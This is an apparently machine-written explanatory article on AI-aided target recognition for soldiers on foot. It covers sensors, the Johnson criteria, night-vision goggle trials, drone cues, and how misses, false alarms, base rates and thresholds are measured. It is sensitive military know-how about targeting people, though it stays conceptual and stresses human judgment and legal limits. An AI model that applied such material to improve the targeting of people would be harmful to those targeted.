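# AI-Assisted Sensing and Target Recognition for Infantry Soldiers

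## What machine perception for infantry means

Machine perception for infantry is the use of sensors and software to find people, vehicles and drones, label them, and show them to soldiers who fight on foot. Military writers call these soldiers dismounted, because they have no vehicle to carry or power their equipment. The software may run in a headset, a rifle sight, a small drone or a map on a phone. In most publicly documented systems, a person receives the output and decides what to do with it.

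Suppose a squad is lying at the edge of a village at night. The squad leader looks towards a garden wall about 60 metres away, and her headset draws a yellow box over it with the word "person". She can't see anyone there, and her headset's thermal camera can't detect anyone either, because the wall blocks the heat of whatever is behind it. The box comes from a small drone that another soldier launched earlier and that is now hovering over the gardens. Headset makers advertise this ability. In Terrill (2026), *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech*, the company's research director, Ernie Basic, says that a wearer with a drone's feed "can start seeing what is going on behind a house".

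### From the sensor to the decision

The drone's camera senses the scene by turning differences in heat into an image. Software then removes noise, steadies the picture and detects regions that differ from their surroundings. It measures features of each region, such as shape and movement, compares them with what it has learned or stored about known objects, and labels the region. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) describes the processing in roughly this order. Newer software often detects and labels objects in a single pass, but it can still get one task right and the other wrong.

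Next the software locates the object by combining its place in the image with the drone's position, height and camera angle, and produces a target report. According to the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, such a report normally gives at least the object's place in the image, its latitude and longitude, one or more categories, and a probability for each category. The drone shares the report over the squad's radios. The soldier's headset tracks her position and the direction she is facing so that it can display the box at the matching spot in her view. She then decides whether to fire, send the drone lower, move two soldiers to a better angle, call out, or wait.

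Mistakes early in this sequence are hard to spot at the end. If the software has labelled a goat "person", the box over the wall looks the same as it would for a man. If the label is right but the report took ten seconds to arrive, someone walking at an ordinary pace will be about 14 metres from the box when it appears.

### Detection, recognition and identification

The military terms for how well a target is seen are older than the software. Detection means noticing that something is there. Recognition means telling what kind of thing it is, such as a person or a vehicle. Identification means telling which type it is, or which side it belongs to. Self, Miller and Dixon (2005), in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets*, revised the US Army's definitions to cover people in towns as well as tanks. They also kept a separate level, classification, for the broad sorting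 that the three-level version includes under recognition.

| Level in Self and colleagues | Vehicle | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something makes the observer look closer | Something makes the observer look closer |
| Classification | Tracked or wheeled | Human or other animal |
| Recognition | Tank or personnel carrier | Carrying a long object in both hands |
| Identification | M1A2 or T-80 tank | The object is a rifle, or it is a rake or shovel |

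The box over the garden wall stops at the second row.

As Self and colleagues use the term, detection does not assume that the object has any military interest. They note that a number of false alarms typically come before a detection. A false alarm is a label where there is no target, and a miss is a target that gets no label.

Identifying a person also establishes less than the term suggests. The Army's definitions from about 1992 counted a target's allegiance as part of identifying it, but the 2005 revision removed allegiance. The revision also added a still finer level, at which an observer can tell an M16 rifle from an AK-47 or a French uniform from a Chinese one, and stated that even this does not confirm whose side the person is on. A buyer therefore has to ask what a device identifies when its manufacturer promises "identification".

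### Automatic and aided recognition

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and labels possible targets in sensor data. Aided target recognition (AiTR) is ATR whose output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. Ratches gives the last stage of a missile's flight as an example of fully automatic ATR, because the seeker finds the target without anyone checking. The squad leader's yellow box is an example of AiTR. The box is a cue, which is a mark, arrow or sound that directs a soldier's attention to a possible target. Gardony and colleagues (2022) write in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* that most current systems use opaque coloured boxes, though some researchers favour a soft glow around the figure.

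The same recognition software could be used in a missile or a headset, so the difference lies in how its output is used. But the term ATR is applied loosely. *Definitions and Performance Measures* uses it for the whole field of military image analysis and classes most ATR systems as aided. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that an Army notice had asked companies for "automatic target recognition" tools to improve soldiers' own ability to detect and identify threats. Army researchers have also used ATR to mean "augmented target recognition". The abbreviation on a data sheet is therefore poor evidence of who decides, and US policy on autonomous weapons is based instead on who selects the target.

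### A label is not permission to attack

Under the law of war, whether a soldier may attack the person behind the wall depends on who that person is and what he or she is doing at the time. Engineers use the word "target" without implying that an attack would be lawful. *Definitions and Performance Measures* applies it to "any object of military interest", including commercial vehicles.

Self and colleagues concede that telling combatants from non-combatants does not fit their hierarchy. An observer has to weigh clothing, posture and carried objects along with what they already know of the situation, then apply the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when soldiers may fire. Much of this depends on situational awareness, which means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Across an area of operations, the military calls this battlespace awareness.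 A cue mostly helps with knowing what is around you. If families have been sheltering in their gardens since the afternoon's shelling, the squad leader may well know it, but the drone's thermal image does not contain that information.

*Augmented Target Recognition Display Recommendations* (Larkin, Geuss, Yu and colleagues, 2020), an Army Research Laboratory paper, gives this missing context as one reason to expect both false alarms and misses. It also notes that the right answer can change while the soldier watches, because people hide and draw weapons. Ratches made a related point about the shift from tank battles to fighting in towns. Detecting a human may once have been enough, but now the soldier must also judge whether that human has hostile intent, which he ranked among the most difficult tasks of interest. Better recognition still helps, largely by ruling out things whose intent doesn't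 need to be judged, such as animals.

### Five kinds of equipment

A headset puts night vision, thermal images, maps and cues in front of the soldier's eyes. A computerised rifle sight picks out a target in the scope and helps the soldier hit it. A small drone carries a camera to places the squad cannot see. A shared digital map, often on a phone, shows each member of a unit the positions and reports the others have sent. A wearable drone detector warns of a hostile drone nearby, for instance by picking up its sound or radio signals.

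Headsets, rifle systems and wearable detectors are at different stages. The US Army is still testing headset prototypes after dropping an earlier design that soldiers found heavy and sometimes nauseating. For rifles, Developments Today's *The Pentagon wants faster decisions against small drones* describes a project that aims, among other things, to tell drones from birds. It starts with remotely operated gun mounts and is meant to reach the small arms of soldiers on foot later. Wearable detectors are already on sale, and FW-MAG's *The Dismounted Soldier of the Future* reports on the next version of one called Wingman. The Army wants something lighter, and *US Army eyes developing soldier-worn drone detection gear* (Seck, 2026) reports early work on a sensor that would use the different sounds of drone models to alert a soldier.

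The drone and the map are the clearest example of how these tools work together. Squads now search a drone's video by eye, which takes a soldier out of the fight for long stretches. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes an exercise in California in which a drone launched, flew to an area, searched it and passed back the targets it had detected, all without further human action. The detections appeared on the map software that soldiers already carry. A squad leader who tried it called it "a game changer" and liked the idea of choosing for himself which detection to put forward for attack. His reaction is encouraging, but the article comes from the Army's own publicity office and gives no figures for false alarms or misses. It also notes that the Army had not yet fielded aided target recognition (AiTR).

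Four months later, Heininger (2025) still wrote in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that there were "no algorithms in foxholes – yet". The Army has since moved to close that gap, and in July 2026 it said it was ready to give the whole force a new command network that should let every level "from Soldier to Corps" run AI software. Being ready to distribute the network does not mean that every squad has working target recognition.

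### Why fighting on foot is the harder case

A tank or helicopter has an engine to power its computers and a frame to carry them, but a soldier on foot has to carry both the computers and their power supply, on top of a load that is already too heavy. The average infantry soldier wears or carries more than 80 items, according to Task & Purpose, and the Army wants to reduce the weight to 55 pounds (25 kg), or no more than 30 percent of body weight. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that batteries for a 72-hour mission typically weigh 15 to 20 pounds, and nearly 30 for some specialists. At the typical weight, batteries alone would take up about 27 to 36 percent of the 55 pounds.

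The equipment's weight might also offset some of the awareness a soldier gains from its display. The National Academies' *Powering the U.S. Army of the Future* (2021) notes that past research often linked heavier loads to slower movement but neglected their effect on situational awareness and marksmanship. A fair test would have to measure both the display's benefit and the weight's effect. Makers' weight figures also need some care, because they may cover only part of the equipment. In DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026), an executive at Anduril, one of the companies building headsets for the Army, gave the weight of its display as about 110 grams, but the wearer also carries a computer, a battery and a controller.

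Power limits what that computer can do. Defence and Security, in an article that draws on the British defence laboratory, reports that a section commander uses an average of about 8 watts over an eight-hour mission, and a rifleman about half that. The commander's total is about 64 watt-hours, and a recognition computer that drew another 8 watts would double it. Nearly all the energy the computer used would become heat in a small case worn against the body. The Army is working on a wearable generator that would charge devices on the march, though it would add to the soldier's load, even at less than 3 pounds. Heininger reports that Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI projects, contrasted the almost unlimited storage and computing at headquarters with what is available at the front.

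Radio links are weak there too, because soldiers stay low behind buildings and hills, their antennas are small, and the enemy may be jamming them. One remedy is to run the recognition on the drone and transmit only the target information, which Ratches already counted among the technology's main attractions. But the squad leader may then receive the word "person" without the image it was based on, which makes it harder to check.

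Through the same lens, a standing man at 60 metres looks more than thirty times as tall as a tank at 3 kilometres, so he should be much easier to recognise. But position errors matter more at short range. If the drone's estimate of a target's position is 5 metres off to one side, the box marking a target at 60 metres lands almost 5 degrees out, perhaps on the neighbour's doorway. At one kilometre, the same error shifts the box by about a third of a degree.

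Soldiers also have very little time. Gardony and colleagues built a simulated checkpoint where participants had to decide whether an approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy before he reached their line. He appeared about 50 metres away and took about 16 seconds to arrive, with around ten civilians in view at any moment. A real patrol must watch in every direction as well. Ratches attributed the demand for recognition software in towns to the combination of a huge area to search, short timelines and the need to tell combatants from non-combatants.

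An army thinking of issuing such equipment needs to know how much better a soldier performs with it than without it, and when the soldier can rely on its output. Equipment that does well on one measure may do poorly on the other. Ratches reported tests in which AiTR cut the time to find targets to about a tenth of what people needed alone, yet in the same article he judged the performance then available "largely deficient" for military needs. The software of 2011 is long out of date, but a device today could still be very fast and too unreliable to trust.

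## The sensors a soldier can use and their limits

Some of that unreliability starts before any recognition software runs. Both the software and the soldier can work only with the detail and contrast that a sensor picks up, and a sensor light enough to carry loses some of both. Most infantry sensors are cameras, which differ mainly in whether they detect light reflected by the target or heat it gives off.

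### Light and heat

A day camera records reflected visible light. It gives sharp, familiar pictures but stops being useful soon after dusk. An image intensifier, the tube inside most night-vision goggles, amplifies faint moonlight and starlight, along with near-infrared light just beyond what the eye can see. At night there is more near-infrared light than visible light, as Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004) explain in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, an Army report on predicting whether a soldier will identify a target.

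An image intensifier needs some light to amplify. Its signal grows in proportion to the light, while random noise grows only with the square root of the light. Cutting the light to a quarter therefore halves the signal-to-noise ratio and makes the picture grainy. Turning up the gain brightens the noise along with the signal. Smoke, fog, dust and bright lamps also spoil the image, and a man in a dark doorway may reflect too little light to show up.

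A thermal camera needs no light. It detects the infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm, usually at wavelengths of 3 to 5 or 8 to 12 micrometres, which pass well through clear air. How well a target shows up depends on the difference in temperature between it and its background. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs give the example of a tank whose wheels and engine glow after a drive. Once the tank has cooled, the operator has to raise the gain to find it, and the detector's noise begins to hide it. A living person stays warm, but sunlit ground can come close to the temperature of skin and clothing. Ordinary window glass blocks most of the longer-wave radiation, so a thermal camera may not detect a man behind a closed window even when he is obvious to the naked eye.

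Thermal images are also harder to read, especially for people without training. A fused goggle lays a thermal image over an intensified one to make warm bodies stand out while keeping paths and doorways visible.

### How much detail it takes

In 1958 John Johnson, at an Army laboratory at Fort Belvoir in Virginia, proposed a way to link a device's resolution to what people can make out with it. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes the method. Johnson moved a target away until trained observers could only just detect it. He then put a pattern of bars with the same contrast as the target in their field of view and made the bars finer until the observers could barely tell them apart. Finally, he counted how many line pairs, each one dark bar and one light bar, would fit across the target's smallest dimension. He did the same for recognition and identification.

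Observers needed a fairly similar number of line pairs for each of nine targets: seven vehicles, a howitzer and a standing soldier. On average, they needed about 1 line pair to detect a target, 4 to recognize it and 6.4 to identify it. Engineers use these figures, called the Johnson criteria, as the level of detail that gives a 50 percent chance of success.

Turning them into distances takes a little arithmetic. Suppose a camera spreads 640 pixels across a field of view of 18 degrees. Each pixel then covers about 0.49 milliradians, a milliradian being the angle that one metre fills at a distance of one kilometre. A line pair needs at least two pixels, or 0.98 milliradians. Let the target's critical dimension be 0.75 metres, which lies between a standing man's width and his height. At a distance of R metres he fills 750/R milliradians, so the number of line pairs across him is

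N = (750/R) / 0.98 ≈ 764/R.

He spans one line pair at roughly 760 metres, four at 190 metres and 6.4 at 120 metres. Other published line-pair counts give different distances, as the table shows. ACQUIRE, an Army model from 1990, measures a target in two dimensions instead of one.

| Line pairs needed, and distance for the example camera | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
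| Johnson, average of nine targets | 1.0 (760 m) | 4.0 (190 m) | 6.4 (120 m) |
| Johnson, standing soldier only | 1.5 (510 m) | 3.8 (200 m) | 8.0 (100 m) |
| ACQUIRE | 0.75 (1,020 m) | 3.0 (250 m) | 6.0 (130 m) |

In every row, the distance at which a soldier can detect a person is several times the distance at which he can identify one. With Johnson's averages, detection is possible at 760 metres and identification at 120, and a man walking towards the camera would take more than seven minutes to get from the first distance to the second. During that time, the soldier may know that someone is coming but be unable to tell what he is carrying.

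An even chance is also a poor standard for a decision to shoot. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give the formula that later models used for other odds. If x is the number of line pairs on the target divided by the number needed for 50 percent success, the chance of success is

P = x^E / (1 + x^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7x.

Halving the distance doubles x and raises the chance from 50 to about 94 percent. With the example camera, an observer has that chance of identifying the man at 60 metres, about the distance to the squad leader's garden wall. At 760 metres, where the observer has an even chance of noticing the man, the chance of identifying him is about one in 200.

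### What shortens the distance

All these figures assume clear air and a target who contrasts with the background and stands in full view. Few people in a firefight stand in full view. If only 0.3 metres of a person shows above a wall, the example distances fall to about 310, 80 and 50 metres. Haze scatters light into the lens and reduces contrast, and heavy fog or smoke may hide the target completely.

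The background affects detection range as much as the air does. Donohue reports experiments from the early 1980s in which David Schmieder and colleagues measured clutter by how much the brightness varied within patches about twice the target's height. For a 50 percent chance of detection, observers needed 0.5 line pairs in low clutter, 1 in moderate clutter and 2.5 in high clutter, so Johnson's single figure for detection applies to moderate clutter. The example camera would detect the same man at about 1,500 metres on a bare slope and at about 300 metres among bushes and rocks roughly his size.

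Donohue also criticized Johnson for not publishing his raw data or describing his observers, and for using model targets in a laboratory without checking the results against real targets in the field. In studies that Donohue cites, some observers consistently found targets two to three times faster than others. Sjaardema and colleagues found that even the newer models mostly leave out such differences.

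Later work fixed many of the other problems with Johnson's method. In 1974 Johnson and Walter Lawson extended it to thermal cameras and lowered the count for recognition from 4 to 3. Other researchers added search time, clutter and, in 2004, the effect of camouflage on a target's heat contrast. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs replaced the measure itself with their TTP metric. Johnson's method depends only on the finest bars an observer can resolve, so it rates two cameras as equal if they resolve the same finest bars, even if one shows coarser, fainter detail far better. The TTP metric adds up how far the target's contrast exceeds the minimum the observer needs, across all visible levels of detail. It can therefore account for digital sampling and edge-sharpening software, which Johnson's method could not. The Johnson criteria are still used for quick estimates and are quite good for that purpose.

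The meaning of identification has also changed to include telling kinds of people apart. *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments*, by Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues, describes a 2010 Army experiment on this task. The researchers used two thermal cameras and three sensors that detect reflected light to film seven actors dressed as nine kinds of person, including a US soldier, an insurgent, a labourer and a reporter. For realism, an insurgent might have a rocket launcher on his shoulder, a labourer a stack of pipes and a reporter a camera. The researchers then blurred the pictures by set amounts.

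For most of the sensors, observers first had to score at least 95 percent on a practice test with sharp images. They then had unlimited time to answer, with only one person in view. Even so, the researchers set the ceiling for an expert at 90 percent, because performance tends to level off there and more pixels would not remove the remaining errors.

### Two field tests of night-vision goggles

Models like these predict what an average observer could do with a given picture. Two older US Army experiments measured what people did with real goggles in the dark. The equipment is out of date, but the reports on both experiments give their designs and numbers in unusual detail.

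*Comparison of Second and Third Generation Night Vision Goggles in Time-Limited Scenarios* (Bender, Bradford and Stefanik, 1991) describes a test of both types of goggles on moonless nights in an Oregon forest in May 1988. Third-generation intensifiers are more sensitive, especially in the near infrared. Four observers sat behind a shutter that opened for 15, 7, 4 or 2 seconds. They looked for up to three National Guardsmen standing still at set distances, though on some trials nobody was there. The observers later swapped goggles so that each used both generations.

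| Site | Distance to the men | Detected, second / third generation | False detections, second / third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under pine trees | 40–50 m | 41% / 79% | 22 / 30 |
| Cluttered vegetation | 30–45 m | 67% / 79% | 56 / 22 |
| Open meadow | 100–130 m | 92% / 97% | 17 / 10 |

Over six nights, the newer goggles detected 2,146 of 2,520 targets, 28 percent more than the older ones, which detected 1,682. The newer goggles helped most under the pines, where there was the least light. Shorter viewing times also reduced detections more with the older goggles. On one night in the meadow, at 120 metres, cutting the viewing time from four seconds to two reduced detections from 35 out of 40 to 21 with the older goggles and from 40 to 34 with the newer ones.

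Clutter changed the kind of mistake observers made. The cluttered site had about as much light as the meadow, but the contrast between the men and their background was only about 10 percent, compared with 60 percent in the open. At the cluttered site, the older goggles produced two and a half times as many false detections as the newer ones (56 against 22), although the two differed little in this respect elsewhere. Eight of the 56 came from one observer who kept reporting a patch of background that looked like a standing man, but excluding them still leaves 48 against 22. The exact ratio deserves little weight because there were only four observers a night, and some had begun to learn the order in which targets appeared before the organisers changed it.

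In the second test, *Enhanced Night Vision Goggle Customer Test*, Carstens, Bonnett and Redden (2006) compared a standard intensifier with a prototype fused goggle. Eight nine-man squads took part at Fort Benning, Georgia, in May and June 2004. The fused goggle's thermal image covered about the middle third of the view, and each soldier could adjust the mix of thermal and intensified images. In the part of the trial closest to a real search, soldiers moved down a 200-metre street in a training village and looked for ten targets among the buildings. The targets were people, heated dummies and unheated dummies.

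The soldiers found 94 percent of the people with the fused goggle and 77 percent with the intensifier alone. The fused goggle also cut their average time to find a person from about 16 seconds to 10. But they found fewer of the unheated targets with it, 67 percent instead of 80. Comments from the rifle range suggest this was because warm targets drew the soldiers' attention, so they shot at those first even when a nearer, cold target was in view. A soldier searching for a tripwire or an abandoned weapon would have reason to turn the heat layer down.

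Better detection did not reliably make soldiers fight better. When squads defended buildings against an attack through smoke, their longest successful shots averaged 49 metres with the fused goggle and 26 with the intensifier, but they hit about the same share of the attackers, 68 percent with the fused goggle and 70 percent with the intensifier. On the firing range, the fused goggle gave no advantage against heated targets, though several of the heating blankets had failed. It also made maps harder to read. With the fused goggle, 32 percent of soldiers could read a grid reference, compared with 76 percent with the intensifier.

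Carstens and colleagues also conclude that fusion lengthened detection ranges in woodland, but their results do not support this. On the woodland course, 38 of 46 soldiers found all three targets with either goggle. In the ambush exercise, teams using the fused goggle spotted patrols at 36 metres instead of 23, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The prototype's thermal camera sometimes restarted and covered the whole view, which may have masked a benefit. A more serious gap is that the researchers planned to count false detections in the village but did not report the counts, which are the figures a buyer would most want given the Oregon results.

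### Drones and longer lenses

The same rules apply to a camera on a small drone as to one on the ground, but the drone can go closer. Closing the distance from 120 metres to 60 doubles the line pairs on the target, and no soldier could safely make that approach on foot. However, a standing man seen from overhead is mostly head and shoulders, tree cover and roofs can hide him, and wind shakes a light aircraft. Viewing angle can matter even for large objects. In Johnson and Lawson's 1974 work, the one observer they tested needed about 3 line pairs to recognise a battleship from the side and 5.5 from the front.

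Alternatively, a longer lens that narrowed the example camera's view from 18 degrees to 9 would double all the distances, but the camera would then cover only a quarter of the area at a time. A person or software would have to sweep that narrow view across the landscape. The Army therefore plans aided recognition for its newest long-range sensors.

One of them is FALCONS (Future Advanced Long-range Common Optical/Netted-fires Sensors), which will replace an older surveillance sensor used by scouts. It uses the Army's third-generation infrared camera, and soldiers are meant to use it from vehicles and on foot. Bortot (2026), in *Soldiers Engage with Advanced Battlefield Sensor Prototypes*, reports that the programme's manager expects the infrared sensor to feed software for detecting and recognising targets, which should reduce the mental load on operators. In February 2026, 13 soldiers tried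 early designs at Fort Belvoir. They commented on handgrips, buttons and screen layouts, so their feedback provides no evidence yet about the sensor's range or how well the software works.

For drones, Army researchers are building the Folded Lightweight Annular Telescope (FLAT), which uses mirrors to fit a long-range telescope into a small, cheap payload and can work with thermal and other cameras. *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to 'see' farther through advanced UAS optics* (Lafontaine, 2026) quotes an engineer on the project who promises much sharper images at longer range than current equipment when recognition software does the searching. The article gives no distances or error rates. The Army planned the first field demonstrations for 2026. It owns the design and intends to pass it to several manufacturers, so if the optics work, they could reach small drones fairly quickly.

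### Distance, sound and radio

A camera shows the direction to a target, but on its own it gives only a rough idea of the distance. A laser rangefinder measures distance by sending out a pulse of light and timing its return. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo from a wall 150 metres away comes back after one microsecond. The device measures the distance to whatever the beam hits, which may be a branch in front of the target, and fog or smoke can weaken the echo or send back a false one. Unlike a camera, a rangefinder also emits light, which an enemy with the right sensor can detect.

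Microphones work without a line of sight. A computer can estimate where a sound came from by comparing when it reaches several of them. But wind, engines and gunfire drown out quiet sources, and walls send back echoes. Sound is also slow. The buzz of a drone 340 metres away takes about a second to arrive, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second moves 20 metres in that time.

Radio-frequency detectors pick up the signals between a drone and its operator, so they can give warning at night or through trees. A single small receiver may give a poor estimate of the drone's distance, and in a crowded area it has to separate hostile signals from those of telephones and the squad's own drones. It may have nothing to detect if the drone flies a stored route in radio silence or trails a fibre-optic cable back to its operator.

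The maker of Wingman, the wearable detector already on sale, is developing a faster version. According to FW-MAG, the company's chief executive said in October 2026 that the new version would use AI to complete its detection cycle four times faster and would weigh 17 percent less. A faster cycle should make the detector less likely to miss a brief transmission. The new version was still a prototype, with testing to come and the first production units due in March 2027. It is meant to send its warnings to the map software on soldiers' phones.

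The Army's own wearable project is much less advanced. Seck reports that the director of the Army centre researching such sensors called it "a very early innovation project". Soldiers had told her colleagues that they feared being watched or targeted without knowing it. The planned sound sensor might work with software that identifies the type of drone. It could also help detect drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which emit no radio signals but still have noisy propellers.

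## How automatic target recognition works and how its errors are counted

Recognition software receives any camera's image as a grid of numbers. In a thermal image, each number represents the heat radiation that reached one pixel. Suppose the drone over the gardens delivers frames of 640 by 512 pixels, and the man behind the wall covers about 10 by 20 of them. The software has to find those 200 pixels among about 330,000 and identify what they show, then repeat this for each new frame.

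### From image to label

Early systems used template matching. Engineers stored a picture of a tank, and the computer slid it across the image and calculated how well the two matched at every position. It is easy to see how such a system reached its answer, but a tank with a cold engine, or one half hidden by a hedge, matches the stored picture poorly. Engineers therefore needed large libraries of templates. Recognizing people would have required even larger ones, because people crouch, turn and carry things. Correlation filters eased the problem by combining many views into one pattern. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) cites a design from as late as 2018 that built these filters into the first layer of a neural network.

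Most current systems use neural networks, which learn what to look for from labelled examples. People first label a collection of images by drawing a box around each object and naming it. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) uses 1,700 drone images with just over 4,100 labels, a small collection for the field. The network starts with arbitrary settings, so its first answers are worthless. After each batch of images, the training program measures how far the answers were from the labels and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. Safdar and colleagues repeated this process for 100 passes through their training images.

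After training, the first layers of the network respond to simple features such as edges and warm patches, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as a turret above a row of wheels. Engineers don't choose the features, and it is often hard to find out which ones the network relies on. The features depend heavily on the training examples. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that most images in the public collection of military vehicles are sharp and have the vehicle in the middle, unlike most images a drone captures over a wood.

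Some systems first pick out candidate regions and then classify each one. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) built one for small drones that search for missing people. A quick test picks the 128 spots that stand out most from their surroundings, and a tiny neural network scores each one. On thermal images, these spots included 91 percent of the people, so most of the misses happened in the scoring.

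Other systems find and classify objects in a single pass over the image. The best known are the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which includes versions small enough to run on a portable computer. With either approach, the software usually gives each region a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Programs for very small infrared targets may score individual pixels instead. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) describes a scheme in which 0 stands for background and 1 for a target.

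The system then marks only the regions that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a region that scores 0.62 for "person" gets a yellow box, but one that scores 0.48 is left unmarked, and the squad leader isn't told that it scored just below the threshold.

### What counts as a hit

Testers measure errors by comparing the boxes the software draws with boxes people have drawn on the same images. A common rule for deciding whether two boxes match is intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. A value of 0.5 or more counts as a hit. Suppose the software's box around a man is the right size but three pixels too far to one side. The boxes share 140 pixels and cover 260, which gives 0.54. If the box is four pixels off, the value drops to 0.43, and the tester records both a miss and a false alarm.

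Other rules would give different results for the same boxes. *Understand Before Detect* (2026), on a system for small infrared targets, counts a detection only if its centre is less than three pixels from the target's centre, so it would also reject the first box. Venkat and Anjali accept any point inside the labelled box or within 1.5 pixels of its edge, and would accept both. Detection rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

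False alarms raise a similar problem. Researchers studying infrared targets often report the false alarm rate as the share of the image that the software wrongly marks. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) warns that this can undercount small false detections and penalise large ones too heavily. Ten wrongly marked specks may cover less of the image than one rock, but they would put ten boxes in front of a soldier. Counting false alarms per frame, or better still per hour, comes closer to what the soldier experiences.

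### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Once the rule is settled, the errors can be counted. A hypothetical detector of armed people correctly flags 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of unarmed people. The table shows its expected results for 1,000 people in each of two places, one where 10 are armed and one where 200 are.

| | 10 armed | 200 armed |
|---|---|---|
| Armed and flagged | 9.5 | 190 |
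| Armed but not flagged (misses) | 0.5 | 10 |
| Unarmed but flagged (false alarms) | 19.8 | 16 |
| Unarmed and not flagged | 970.2 | 784 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 32% | 92% |

The first four rows form a confusion matrix, which counts each combination of what an object is and how the software labels it. A larger matrix, with more classes, can show how often the software labels a tractor as a tank. Recall, which military engineers call the probability of detection, is the share of real targets that the software flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

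The detector is equally good in both places, but in the first about two flags in three are wrong. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of armed people among all those it examines. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of unarmed people wrongly flagged, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

When p is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, because even a small share of a large group is many people. If one person in a hundred is armed, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one unarmed person in 940, instead of one in 50, for nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

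The lack of a flag is more reassuring where few people are armed. About one unflagged person in 1,900 has a weapon there, compared with about one in 80 where more people are armed. A soldier should therefore be careful about trusting a flag on a quiet street and, in a firefight, about assuming that an unflagged person is unarmed.

Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people whom the detector gets right, barely reflects this. It is 98 percent at the first location and 97 percent at the second. A device that never flagged anyone would score 99 percent at the first location.

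Published precision figures depend on the test set's base rate, the share of images that contain a target. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), a weapon detector reached a precision of 94.3 percent and a recall of 90.2 percent on 2,191 images it had not seen in training. All but 444 of those images, about 80 percent, contained a weapon. If only one image in a hundred contained a weapon, and false detections were equally common in images with and without weapons, the same detector's precision would fall to about 17 percent. The complete system adds a stricter confidence filter and requires agreement across several frames, which should remove some false detections, but the 94.3 percent figure would still be a poor guide to precision on patrol.

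### Moving the threshold

An army can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more targets. Venkat and Anjali measured this trade-off on colour photographs from mountain search exercises, using YOLO11n, a small standard detector. They used pictures from one location to set two thresholds, one that allowed an average of 0.5 false alarms per picture and one that allowed 1, and tested both on pictures from other locations.

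With the stricter setting, the detector found 45 percent of the people and produced 0.87 false alarms per picture. With the looser setting, it found 53 percent and produced 1.68. Both false alarm rates exceeded their limits because thresholds carry over badly to new places. The pictures averaged about two people each, so the looser setting produced about five more false alarms for each additional person it found. Precision fell from roughly 50 percent to 38 percent. A rescue team looking for a lost child may find that increase acceptable.

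A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of targets detected against the share of non-targets wrongly flagged, with one point for each possible threshold. A threshold of 0 flags everything and puts the detector in the top right corner, and a threshold above the highest score flags nothing and puts it in the bottom left. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Images have no natural number of non-targets, since every patch of grass could count as one, so many studies put false alarms per frame on the horizontal axis instead. An ordinary ROC curve does not depend on the base rate, so our detector of armed people would have the same curve in both places.

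The main measure in most recent papers is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, testers lower the threshold step by step, average the precision over all levels of recall, and then average the results across classes. mAP is a fair way to compare two detectors on the same images. But a soldier uses the device at one threshold, and mAP doesn't show how many misses and false alarms to expect at that threshold.

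The best threshold depends on the harm each kind of error does. Lafontaine (2026), in *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection*, describes an Army prototype that looks for explosives from vehicles and robots, including a robot dog. A missed mine can kill whoever comes next, while a false alarm mostly causes delay, so a low threshold makes sense until the stops expose the column to enemy fire. Labeling a man as armed needs a higher threshold, because a false alarm may get him killed. One device could use a low threshold for "look here" and a high one for "weapon". The article describes the prototype's recognition as "millisecond-fast" but gives no rate for either kind of error.

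Checking several frames can cut false alarms without raising the threshold. In an earlier version of Venkat and Anjali's two-stage system, a short memory across frames cut false alarms from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame with no clear change in recall. But the soldier has to wait longer, because at two frames a second, confirming a detection in a third frame takes one second.

Many devices could also show the score, such as "person, 90 percent". The score is useful only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the detections it scores at 90 percent are correct. Testers check this by grouping detections by score and counting the correct ones in each group. Neural networks' scores are often too high, and engineers can correct them by rescaling them using fresh data. The correction holds only while the base rate stays the same. Suppose engineers set our detector to show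 "92 percent" beside each flag because that was its precision where 200 people in 1,000 were armed. Where 10 in 1,000 are armed, it would still show 92 percent, but only 32 percent of the flags would be correct.

### What a label can mean

All these measures treat the human labels as the truth, so a perfect score means that the software agrees with the people who labelled the images, using the categories those people chose. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merges cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single class, "vehicle", to test models trained on civilian images. That is sensible for its purpose, but a detector that labelled every bus and every tank "vehicle" would make no errors by this measure, and a soldier would still have to tell the buses from the tanks.

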